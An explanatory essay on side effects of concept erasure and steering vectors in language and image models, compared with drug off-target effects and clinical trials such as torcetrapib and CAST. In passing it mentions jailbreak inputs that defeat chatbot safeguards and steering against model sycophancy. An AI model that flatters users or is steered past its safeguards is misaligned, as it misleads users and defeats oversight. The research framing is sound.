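| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

The gap is the difference between the two dialects in how often the classifier recognises a tweet's true sentiment.

These figures allow an estimate of how much of the harm is off-target, though Ravfogel and colleagues don't make one. In the balanced data, dialect gives no clue to sentiment, and accuracy is 76 per cent. In the most skewed data it is 84 per cent, presumably because the classifier gains 8 points by using dialect. Losing those 8 points is on-target. But erasure lowered accuracy by 17 points, to 67 per cent, so about half of the loss seems to be off-target. The estimate is rough because the classifiers learned from different data.

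This loss occurred even though the researchers had tried to prevent the failure in the nurse example. They trained each of INLP's classifiers on tweets of a single sentiment, so that sentiment could not help predict dialect.

### A classifier that picks up the wrong features

In the nurse example, INLP's first classifier isolated the gender number. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier can fail to do this even when that number is all it needs. Standard training favours the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the groups, and a classifier can widen that gap by also using features of the task.

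Changing the gender number to 3 for the female surgeons and −3 for the male nurses shows how. The people closest to the dividing line are now female nurses at (1, 1) and male surgeons at (−1, −1), who differ in profession as well as gender. Using gender alone would leave a gap of 1 on each side of the line, but weighting both numbers equally leaves a gap of 1.41, so the classifier uses both. Projecting out its direction moves the female nurses and the male surgeons to the same point, (0, 0), so the professions of 80 people out of 100 become indistinguishable. The female surgeons end up at (2, −2) and the male nurses at (−2, 2), so their genders are still easy to distinguish.

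Kumar and colleagues isolated off-target harm by training classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The classifiers had no reason to use the concept, so erasing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60 per cent whenever there was a correlation.

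Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to fall, a common precaution, can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words and the concept to be erased was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80 per cent of the examples. When accuracy began to fall, after about seven rounds, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. The classifier had originally ignored length, but INLP had mixed length into the features that the classifier relied on.

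Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifiers fixed in these experiments, and retraining them might have recovered some of the accuracy. They found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a model to do its task while preventing a second classifier from detecting the concept. This method left some of the concept in place and could cause a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it. LEACE avoids this error because it needs no trained classifier, but it still removes task information that is correlated with the concept.

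### Removing random directions as a control

Researchers also erase concepts to find out whether a model uses them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this *Amnesic Probing*. If BERT gets worse at guessing hidden words once INLP has removed parts of speech, they take this as evidence that BERT was using parts of speech. Removing anything from a model may harm it, though, so they also removed the same number of random directions:

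| Information removed | Directions | Hidden words guessed, no removal | Random directions removed | Information removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 820 | 57% | 5% | 5% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 675 | 57% | 25% | 6% |
| Broad parts of speech | 240 | 57% | 55% | 33% |
| Types of name, such as person or place | 95 | 58% | 57% | 48% |
| Starts of phrases | 35 | 58% | 57% | 57% |

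Removing 820 directions, whether random or tied to grammatical relations, left nothing of BERT's activations, because they have fewer than 820 dimensions. The test is therefore uninformative for grammatical relations, though without the random control they would have looked like the most important information of all. The result for broad parts of speech is much more convincing, because removing 240 random directions did almost no harm.

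Much of that harm looks on-target. BERT's accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", and from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions. In one case it replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent, which makes sense because knowing that a word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, while knowing that it is a conjunction leaves few.

The control rules out the number of removed directions as the cause of the harm. Random vectors serve as a similar control in steering. The control can't rule out that INLP also removed useful features correlated with parts of speech, because removing random directions mostly leaves those features intact. Kumar and colleagues point out that their clean classifiers would fail the amnesic test, which would wrongly suggest that the classifiers had used the concept.

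In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct part of speech back and retrained its final layer. Accuracy rose to 66 per cent, above the original 57. They read a full recovery as a sign that the missing label can account for the damage. But the label is also a strong hint about the hidden word, so the gain could conceal the loss of other features.

A comparison of two erasure methods gives a better estimate of off-target harm. *LEACE* describes an experiment that removed parts of speech at every layer of several larger language models. It compared LEACE with SAL, which projects out the same kind of direction at right angles. The scores are the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better:

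| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL and LEACE both prevent linear classifiers from detecting parts of speech, so any harm SAL did beyond LEACE's was avoidable. SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE raised it by 1.04, so at least 59 per cent of SAL's harm was off-target. In Pythia 12B, the share was at least 37 per cent.

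LEACE probably does off-target harm as well. After losing part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word. That loss alone should not have this effect, because the rest of the context should still help the model predict. A likely reason is that the later layers received activations unlike any in training.

### Concepts that survive the check

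A linear check can't detect information that can only be recovered with a more complex rule. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance on the word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy. The nurse example shows how this is possible. After LEACE, the women are at 0.4 and −1.6 and the men at 1.6 and −0.4. No single cut-off separates the women from the men, but three cut-offs do.

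A model can also rebuild a concept after it is erased. Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. With the words visible, classifiers trained on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When the words were hidden, removal from the second layer had a more lasting effect, and later classifiers were only 33 to 42 per cent accurate. The LEACE paper deals with this by erasing the concept again at each layer.

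Bias can return after erasure if information about the erased concept survives within task groups. In a test where a classifier identified people's professions from short biographies, LEACE cut the average gap between the sexes within each profession from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE had made the average activations for women and men equal across all professions combined, so differences could remain within a single profession, such as nursing.

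He and colleagues found the same weakness in hospital data. They imagined a hospital that shares an image model's activations so that others can detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. In their 19,237 X-rays, a collapsed lung appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without.

After LEACE, tubes were still detectable from the activations among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital would wrongly conclude that the tubes were hidden if it only compared detection from the activations with guessing from the diagnosis, because guessing did better.

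Their remedy is to make the averages equal within each diagnosis and to accept that the diagnosis itself still carries some information about the tubes. In the nurse example, this would leave activations that depend only on profession. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost after LEACE, and the tubes were about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as they were after LEACE.

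Researchers can also partly predict this side effect. In the simplest version of He and colleagues' formula, the gap between the two most common groups shrinks to 1 − β times its former size, where β is the difference in task rates between the concept groups. For the nurses and surgeons, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the gap between female nurses and male surgeons falls from 2 to 0.8, as in the table. The researchers tested a fuller version on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models, and its predictions tracked the measured losses. The formula needs only statistics from before the erasure, but it covers a single task that someone has already named and labelled.

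### Image generators

Developers also erase concepts from text-to-image models to stop them from copying an artist's style or a real person's face. According to *VisualErase* (2026), many of these methods redirect the prompt so that words naming the concept produce a picture of something else. Such a method can break the link between the words and the concept but leave the model able to draw the concept.

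*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives examples of both incomplete erasure and damage to related concepts. After a leading method erased "car", the model could still draw a red car, which a check using only the word "car" would have missed. In another example, erasing "red car" affected pictures of a red bus. This harm is off-target, and it probably arises because the two prompts share a colour and a broad category. These examples don't show how often either failure occurs.

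*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also reports that erased concepts can reappear when a prompt uses similar words. It says that most benchmarks focus on how completely a concept is erased and do little to test whether the model can still draw similar but distinct concepts. A method that erased every vehicle along with the red car could therefore score well on these benchmarks.

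## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Language model researchers already borrow from medicine. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a whole medical system for AI models, in which a changed prompt counts as non-invasive treatment, ROME and MEMIT as targeted drugs, and full fine-tuning as chemotherapy. Jeong admits that the part on treatment is entirely theoretical. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, includes "dose response" and "off-target preservation" among six properties to test in an intervention. Liu took the therapeutic window from pharmacology. The comparison below is an informal attempt, not drawn from any of these works, to see how far the parallel with drugs such as torcetrapib goes.

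| | Drugs | Models | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A protein, such as CETP | A direction or a stored fact | Loosely, because researchers estimate the target from examples |
| Dose | The amount taken, and for how long | Steering strength, or the number of edits | Well |
| Off-target effect | Torcetrapib raises aldosterone | Steering against hallucination shifts political answers | In principle, but it is harder to prove in models |
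| Screening panel | Tests on proteins linked to harm | Overlap with known directions, exams | Partly |
| Trial | Thousands of patients, assigned at random | The same prompts with and without the intervention | Models are much easier to test |
| Patient population | People like those in the trial | Other models and other inputs | Poorly |

### Target and dose

The comparison with drugs holds best for dose. Steering has a useful range of strengths between too little and too much, and the harm from knowledge edits grows as more are made. In both fields, equal amounts can have different effects. Five milligrams is a normal daily dose of warfarin but far too little aspirin to protect the heart. Similarly, two steering vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

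The comparison is weaker for targets. A drug target such as CETP is a protein with a definite structure, and an animal either has it or doesn't. A steering vector is an average over examples, so different examples give a different vector, and nobody can look up the correct one. With concept erasure, the target also depends on whether the aim is, for example, to remove gender itself or everything that helps predict it. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a stored fact to a layer didn't show where to edit it, even though a stored fact looks more like a physical target.

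### Showing that an effect came through the target

The most direct test of a drug's mechanism is to remove the target and see whether the effect remains. Torcetrapib, for example, affects blood pressure even in rats, which lack its target, CETP, so that effect is off-target. Cancer researchers can run the same test on tumour cells by disabling the target's gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool.

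Drug researchers can also look for mutations that make a drug stop working. The cancer researcher Jason Sheltzer gives the example of the leukaemia drug imatinib in an interview with Wang, *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer*. Charles Sawyers traced cases of resistance to small mutations in the target protein that prevented the drug from binding. If a small change to the target makes a drug fail, the drug was very probably working through that target.

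Steering has no good equivalent of these tests. Removing a direction from the activations before steering achieves little, because the steering vector adds it back. A researcher would have to disable the parts of the later layers that respond to the direction, and usually nobody knows which parts those are. Li and Kasneci removed a learned direction from their steering vectors and most of the harm disappeared, but changing the vectors is like changing the drug rather than the patient.

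Researchers instead compare a steering vector with other vectors that should lack its intended effect:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Closest test of a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any push of this size would do | An arbitrary compound, at the same weight |
| Vector from the same examples with shuffled labels | The examples produce the effect, whatever their labels | A close chemical relative that doesn't bind to the target |
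| Random vector that disturbs unrelated outputs equally | Any equally disruptive push would do | None |
| The real vector, reversed | The effect doesn't depend on which way the vector points | None |

To shuffle the labels, a researcher tosses a coin for each pair of examples to decide which one counts as positive, then builds the vector as usual. The third control requires a measure of disturbance. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with it, q:

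KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence between the token probabilities before and after steering is a sum over all possible tokens, and it is zero if steering changes nothing. If two tokens were equally likely before steering and have probabilities of 71 and 29 per cent afterwards, the divergence is about 0.1. Researchers measure it on prompts unrelated to the steered behaviour and adjust the strength of each vector until all the vectors produce the same divergence.

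Drug researchers can't match compounds in this way because no single number measures all of a drug's off-target effects. They also can't give a patient a negative dose of a drug such as torcetrapib, whereas researchers can reverse a steering vector by changing its sign.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, applied these controls to a vector against sycophancy in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They compared it with 960 other vectors, all scaled to a divergence of about 0.1, and measured how far each one shifted the model's scores towards the less sycophantic of two answers. The real vector shifted them by 4.23. The controls did as follows, where the spread is the standard deviation of their cosine similarity to the real vector:

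| Control vectors, 320 of each kind | Spread of similarity | Shift that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

On average, the purely random vectors had 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect. About a quarter of the effect might therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction, perhaps because any disturbance weakens its preference for the sycophantic answer. But most of the effect depends on direction, because the random vectors did much less than the real one, and the real vector's exact reverse shifted the scores by −3.90.

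The real vector did not do significantly better than the vectors with shuffled labels by the researchers' strict standard (the adjusted p-value was 0.016, and they required less than 0.01). The labels may still matter. If all the pairs of examples differed in exactly the same way, for example, any shuffled vector would be a multiple of that one difference, and scaling it to the required strength would give either the real vector or its reverse.

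Real pairs are less uniform, but a quarter of the shuffled vectors still had a similarity above 0.5 to the real one. The four that outperformed the real vector all had similarities above 0.8. A shuffled vector is like a supposedly inactive relative of a drug that often still binds to the target. Luo and colleagues show that collecting more pairs doesn't solve this, because the spread depends mainly on how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference.

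Reversing exactly half of the pairs should help, because it cancels out whatever all the pairs have in common. Luo and colleagues reversed eight of every 16 pairs to test a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. The vector beat all three kinds of control in both models they tried, so the standard is strict but can be met. However, fairly small departures from the test's assumptions could overturn even these passes.

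*How Far Can You Steer?* used the same three kinds of comparison (length, shuffled labels and KL divergence) at 109 settings. The average effect of each control was close to zero, far below that of the real vectors. For shuffled labels, however, an average near zero is weak evidence, because a shuffled vector is as likely to point against the real one as along it, so strong effects in opposite directions cancel out. The spread of the effects would be more informative, but the study had only 20 shuffled vectors per setting.

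*SteerCheck* also shows that a steering direction has little resemblance to a binding site. Control vectors with a similarity of about 0.30 to the real steering vector (an angle of 73 degrees) had 73 per cent of its effect. Very different vectors can therefore be mistaken for the vector for the same behaviour, and each may have its own side effects. This result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so it may not be typical.

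Comparing several drugs that have the same target is a test from pharmacology that carries over well to steering. A developer can build several vectors for one behaviour, using different examples and methods. A side effect that appears with all of them is probably on-target, and one that appears with only some is probably off-target. The sets of examples must not share an incidental feature, though. If the behaviour were agreeableness and only the agreeable answers in every set were in French, all the vectors would also push the model towards French, and this off-target effect would look on-target.

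### Success by the wrong route

An intervention can also produce the intended result without acting through its target. *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* (Lin, Giuliano and colleagues, 2019) reports using CRISPR to remove the supposed targets of drugs in clinical testing. The study tested ten drugs aimed at six proteins, according to *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* Every drug worked just as well on cells that lacked its target. One of them, OTS964, killed cancer cells by blocking a different protein, CDK11.

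Sheltzer's group had found the problem by accident. To check that their method worked, they disabled MELK, a protein that cancer cells supposedly needed, and the cells kept growing. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* reports this result in all 13 cancer cell lines tested. It also reports that a MELK inhibitor in clinical trials was stopping cell division by acting on some other target.

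Much of the earlier evidence for these drug targets came from RNA interference, an older way of silencing genes that often silences unintended ones too. In one earlier screen, all 34 top candidate molecules lowered the level of the same unintended protein. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in models, where a classifier trained to detect one concept also picked up features of another.

Steering can also score well for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores hid this.

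An invented example shows how a score can hide such a failure. Suppose that a model completes sentences with a stereotype, the opposite of the stereotype or something unrelated. The score is the share of related answers, multiplied by a measure of balance that is 1 when stereotypes and their opposites are equally common and 0 when one of them never occurs:

| | Stereotype | Opposite | Unrelated | Score |
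|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Steering suppresses stereotypes | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Steering suppresses unrelated answers | 60% | 36% | 4% | 0.72 |

In the last row, the score improves even though the model gives more stereotyped answers than before. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* explains the real result with the unconfirmed hypothesis that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more.

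The cancer drugs killed cancer cells, though for an unexpected reason, whereas steering the fine-tuned models mostly failed to change the behaviour it targeted. This steering was therefore more like torcetrapib, which improved cholesterol without preventing heart attacks.

A closer parallel to the cancer drugs would be a vector that makes a model less sycophantic by making it contradict people. Luo and colleagues tested for this with 64 facts, each used in two prompts, one where the user was wrong about the fact and one where the user was right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. But in three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict the user whether or not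 the user was right.

The models' written replies showed a different pattern from their scores. Three people rated the replies and found that steering raised the DeepSeek model's share of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. Qwen's replies hardly changed, although it had done better on the scores. A language model meant to take over the rating agreed too poorly with the human raters to be reliable. The apparent route can therefore depend on how researchers measure the outcome.

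Sheltzer tells Wang that a drug that prolongs survival is terrific even if nobody is sure how it works, but that doctors need to know the mechanism to choose the right drug for each patient. The mechanism matters in steering too, because developers can't test every input a model will receive, and knowing how a vector works helps them predict where it will fail. For example, a vector that works by making a model oppose its users will do harm whenever the users are right.

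### Screening for known harms

Before a drug reaches patients, its developer usually tests it on a panel of proteins. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* reports that these panels usually contain 80 to 100 proteins and that the industry has no standard list. The best-known protein on them is hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block it can delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat and cause dangerous rhythms. *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* reports that few proteins have well-established links to side effects and that scientists disagree about the strength of the evidence for proteins other than hERG.

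Panels also have large gaps. Many cancer drugs act on kinases, a family of enzymes with more than 500 members in humans. *The Missing Enzymes* reports that recommended safety panels used to include one kinase or none, and the latest includes 20. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* lists 44 panel proteins with links to side effects, and only seven of them are enzymes.

In January 2016, one volunteer died and four others went to hospital with neurological symptoms during the first human trial of BIA 10-2474. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Earlier volunteers had tolerated a single dose of 100 mg, or 20 mg a day for ten days. The harm appeared after five or six days at 50 mg a day, and the main suspected cause is the drug's effect on enzymes.

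Animal studies had shown some signs of the drug's toxicity. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* mentions animal deaths at high doses, and weakness and unsteady movement at lower ones. But nobody inferred from these signs that the volunteers' dose could cause fatal brain injury.

In *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (2017), van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues compared BIA 10-2474 with another FAAH inhibitor that had caused no serious harm in trials. At a low concentration, both were selective. At 50 times that concentration, the safer drug had only one major off-target among about 60 related enzymes, while BIA 10-2474 blocked several, many of them involved in processing fats. At about 20 times the highest concentration in the volunteers' blood, BIA 10-2474 also changed the levels of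 54 of 161 fats in human nerve cells. At a comparable multiple, the safer drug caused fewer changes, most of them expected.

The comparison makes it unlikely that blocking FAAH caused the harm, which appeared at 10 to 50 times the dose needed to block the enzyme. It doesn't prove which off-target effect was responsible, as van Esbroeck and colleagues acknowledge, and the cause is still unproven. They also found that the drug blocked the human forms of two of the other enzymes more strongly than the mouse forms, which is one way animal tests can understate a risk to people.

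The nearest equivalent of testing a drug against a panel of proteins is measuring a steering vector's overlap with a list of directions linked to harm, such as the refusal direction. But overlap with the refusal direction did not predict changes in refusal across the many vectors that Ong and colleagues tested. Exams and jailbreak tests are more like animal studies, because they measure the intervention's effect on the whole system.

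These tests also miss some side effects. Some of the interventions in *How Far Can You Steer?* were held to a 3-point limit on three exams, but they still raised perplexity on ordinary text, which the limit didn't cover, by an average of 6.6 per cent. Researchers agree no more than drug companies do on what to measure, and the broadest studies of steering each used their own list of behaviours or abilities.

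Developers could easily adopt a practice from drug screening, where companies usually test a compound at a single high concentration to detect weak binding too. BIA 10-2474, for example, looked selective at a low concentration. Developers could likewise test a steering vector well above the strength they plan to use. They would have to stay below the strength at which the model produces gibberish, because specific side effects would no longer be visible.

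### What models make easier, and what they don't

Models are much easier to test than people. ILLUMINATE needed thousands of patients partly because nobody could see how the same patient would have done on the other pill. A researcher can give the same prompt to two identical copies of a model, steer only one, and repeat this thousands of times. A failed experiment harms no patient. The researcher can also restore the model by removing the vector or reloading the original weights, whereas anacetrapib stayed in some patients' blood for years.

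Researchers can also inspect every number inside a model, even after the experiment. Luo and colleagues calculated the similarities of their control vectors only after seeing the results, by rebuilding each vector exactly from its recorded random seed. Researchers who later looked for early signs of harm in the ILLUMINATE trial had to rely on stored blood samples.

These advantages make it easy to measure a side effect once someone thinks to look for it. But they don't provide a list of possible side effects, and researchers can read every activation without knowing what it means. They also can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of just 20 tokens.

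The comparison with drugs is weakest for the patient population. Patients could correspond to the models that developers steer or to the inputs that users type, and results often fail to carry over to new models or new inputs. Luo and colleagues used the same method to build a new vector from fact-checking claims for each of three models. The vector shifted Qwen's scores in the intended direction, failed the test in DeepSeek and shifted Gemma's scores the wrong way. None of the three models became reliably more accurate at choosing the right answer. Drugs can also act differently in different species, but human patients share most of their biology with the people in a trial. Developers often replace their models, and each new model needs its own vector and tests.

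Inputs are even harder to control. A regulator can limit a drug to patients like those in the trial, and a doctor can refuse to prescribe it to anyone else. A public chatbot has to respond to whatever people type, including jailbreaks from users looking for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Nobody selects patients for a drug because it is likely to harm them, but steering did some of its worst damage on inputs selected in this way, as in Goyal and Daumé III's jailbreak tests.

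## What knowledge of one mechanism can predict

Nobody can test a language model on every input, so claims about untested inputs must rely partly on an explanation of why the model behaves as it does. Doctors have the same difficulty when a patient differs from the people in a trial. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much knowing a mechanism helps, and sceptics often cite a trial of heart drugs from the late 1980s.

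### Drugs that removed a warning sign

Heart attack survivors who often have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Suppressing these beats therefore looked like a way to save lives, and several drugs could do it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three of them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo.

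The design favoured the drugs. Patients first tried them, and only those whose extra beats went away continued to the main part of the trial. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients qualified, and the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months were:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
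|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second phase, which tested moricizine, also ended early because more patients died on the drug. Doctors already knew that flecainide could disturb the heart's rhythm. But *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a paper on the interim results, reports that more than 3,000 patients had taken flecainide or encainide before CAST without any sign of a danger this serious.

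The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, like HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib trial. They helped predict who would die because they were correlated with the risk of death. But a surrogate can show whether a treatment saves lives only if it reflects everything the treatment does to that risk, and the disappearance of the extra beats didn't reflect what else the drugs were doing to the heart.

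Doctors need surrogate measurements. Tonelli and Williamson (2020), in *Mechanisms in clinical practice*, point out that nobody treating high blood pressure can wait for a stroke to find out whether the treatment works. They recommend measurements that lie on a well-understood causal path, close to the outcome, and that behave consistently across patients.

CAST also left open why the patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these arrhythmias doesn't improve survival and can increase mortality. This is sensible advice about the drugs that were available, but it goes further than the evidence. As Berzuini and Bernardinelli (2026), in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research*, explain, the trial compared drug with placebo, so the difference in deaths combines the effect of suppression with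 every other effect of the drugs. They describe three explanations, each of which points to different research:

| Explanation | Next step |
|---|---|
| Extra beats contribute to sudden death, but the drugs also do harm by a separate route | Look for a drug without the other effect |
| The way these drugs suppress the beats is itself harmful | Suppress the beats by other means |
| Damage to the heart causes both the beats and the deaths | Choose another target |

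The last explanation accounts for the lack of benefit but not for the extra deaths. If it is right, the drugs must also have been toxic in some way, as torcetrapib must have been. Moricizine's failure doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three drugs block the same kind of channel in heart cells and may cause the same harm.

### Why such reasoning goes wrong

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) treats mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences from an intervention to an outcome that matters to patients. For the heart drugs, the chain ran from the pill to the heart, then to fewer extra beats, and then to fewer deaths. Researchers had good evidence for every link except the last. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

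His main objection is that knowledge of mechanisms is incomplete. A drug may act through mechanisms nobody has identified, and a good explanation of the known ones makes people less likely to look for others. For example, oestrogen lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and reduces clotting, so hormone replacement therapy ought to protect the heart, and in early studies the women who took it did have less heart disease. A large randomised trial then found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among the women who took it. In the earlier studies, women on the therapy were also less likely to be murdered, which suggested that they differed from the other women in ways unrelated to the treatment.

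Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, add that a mechanism found in the laboratory may operate differently outside it. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But in a clinical study it did not reduce people's levels of certain steroids, presumably because the body compensated. Similarly, a steering vector can pass a multiple-choice test but have a different effect when the model writes free text.

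Mechanisms can also produce the opposite of the expected effect, which doctors call a paradoxical response. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, antidepressants can deepen depression, and drugs for irregular heartbeats can cause them. Howick mentions a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. When Panickssery and colleagues added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B, the model scored slightly lower for sycophancy, which looks like a mild paradoxical response.

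Tonelli and Williamson reply that paradoxical responses show only an incomplete understanding of the mechanism. They may be right, and a full account of the brain might explain why a given patient has a seizure. But a doctor has to decide with the knowledge available now, so it makes little difference whether the mechanism is irregular or merely unknown.

The last objection is about circularity. Suppose a drug works in one group of people and a doctor wants to know whether it will work in another. The doctor could check that the second group has the same mechanism, but the philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out that someone who knew the second group's mechanism well enough would no longer need the study of the first. Steel proposes comparing only the steps most likely to differ. Howick and colleagues think this fails because checking those steps still requires studying the second group.

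Tonelli and Williamson have a better answer to this objection. Finding a mechanism in the second group shows that the drug could work there, but the mechanism alone doesn't show that the drug makes an overall difference. The original trial is still needed for that, so the reasoning isn't circular.

### When a mechanism is enough

Howick thinks mechanistic reasoning can count as good evidence if it meets two conditions, which he developed from earlier work with Glasziou and Aronson. First, the chain from intervention to outcome must have no gaps, meaning researchers have identified the mechanisms and know how they behave under the intervention. Second, the reasoning must account for the fact that the mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

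Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Earlier studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Since a smaller obstruction lets more air through, Howick argues that doctors could conclude without a further trial that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe. Researchers did run the trial and found that it helped. The argument was sound largely because clinical studies had already looked for severe side effects, so doctors who understood this one mechanism also had direct evidence that the treatment's other effects did little harm.

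Tonelli and Williamson defend predicting from a mechanism, and their best example is ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. The disease comes from faults in a protein that carries chloride through the surface of cells. In a small group of patients, the protein reaches the surface but works poorly, and ivacaftor makes it work better. The drug improved these patients' lung function even though nobody fully understands how the faulty protein damages the lungs.

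Partial knowledge of the mechanism was clearly enough to find ivacaftor, a good drug, but such knowledge also led to torcetrapib, and researchers could tell the good drug from the bad one only by testing both. Ivacaftor's later use is stronger evidence that partial knowledge can help predict a drug's effects. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration extended its approval to patients with other mutations of the same type, without randomised trials in those patients. A trial in 213 people had already measured the drug's combined effects through all mechanisms, so knowledge of the one mechanism was needed only to apply that result to people with slightly different mutations.

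Other philosophers hold the Russo–Williamson thesis, described in *The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023). It says that to establish that a treatment works, one normally has to show both that the outcome is correlated with the treatment and that some mechanism can explain the correlation. For example, a pooled analysis of randomised trials found better results with homeopathy than with placebo, but few doctors conclude that homeopathy works, because no plausible mechanism connects the remedy to the recovery.

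Doubts about a proposed mechanism can be useful, as they were with the sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa. One rigorous trial found that it worked, but many doctors considered the mechanism speculative and were slow to prescribe it. Later trials found no benefit, and the drug left the market. Howick would say that critics can usually find the faults of a weak trial without appealing to mechanisms. His example is a study in which people prayed for patients who had left hospital years before. The study found shorter fevers and hospital stays, but the differences were tiny and deaths were no lower.

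EBM+, a proposal to add evidence of mechanisms to evidence-based medicine, turns the thesis into a rule. Reviewers rate the evidence for the correlation and the evidence for a mechanism, then give the causal claim the lower of the two ratings. Under this rule, the claim that a steering vector makes a model safer on certain inputs gets a low rating if nobody has measured the vector's net effect on those inputs, even if its mechanism is convincing.

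The defenders don't claim that a mechanism can replace a trial. Wilde says that evidence of a net effect comes from the correlation, which is how the approach deals with incomplete knowledge. Howick, though a critic, would sometimes let doctors skip the trial.

### Adding up the routes

The disagreement is easier to judge with the logic written out. Let an intervention affect an outcome by *k* routes, with effects E₁ to Eₖ. The net effect is

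N = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₖ = E₁ + R

where R is the total for all routes except the first. (Where risks multiply, as in the torcetrapib calculation, their logarithms add in the same way.) Suppose that we know E₁ exactly and nothing about R. Then N could be any number at all, because for any value of N there is an R that produces it. Knowing one route perfectly therefore fixes neither the size of the net effect nor its sign.

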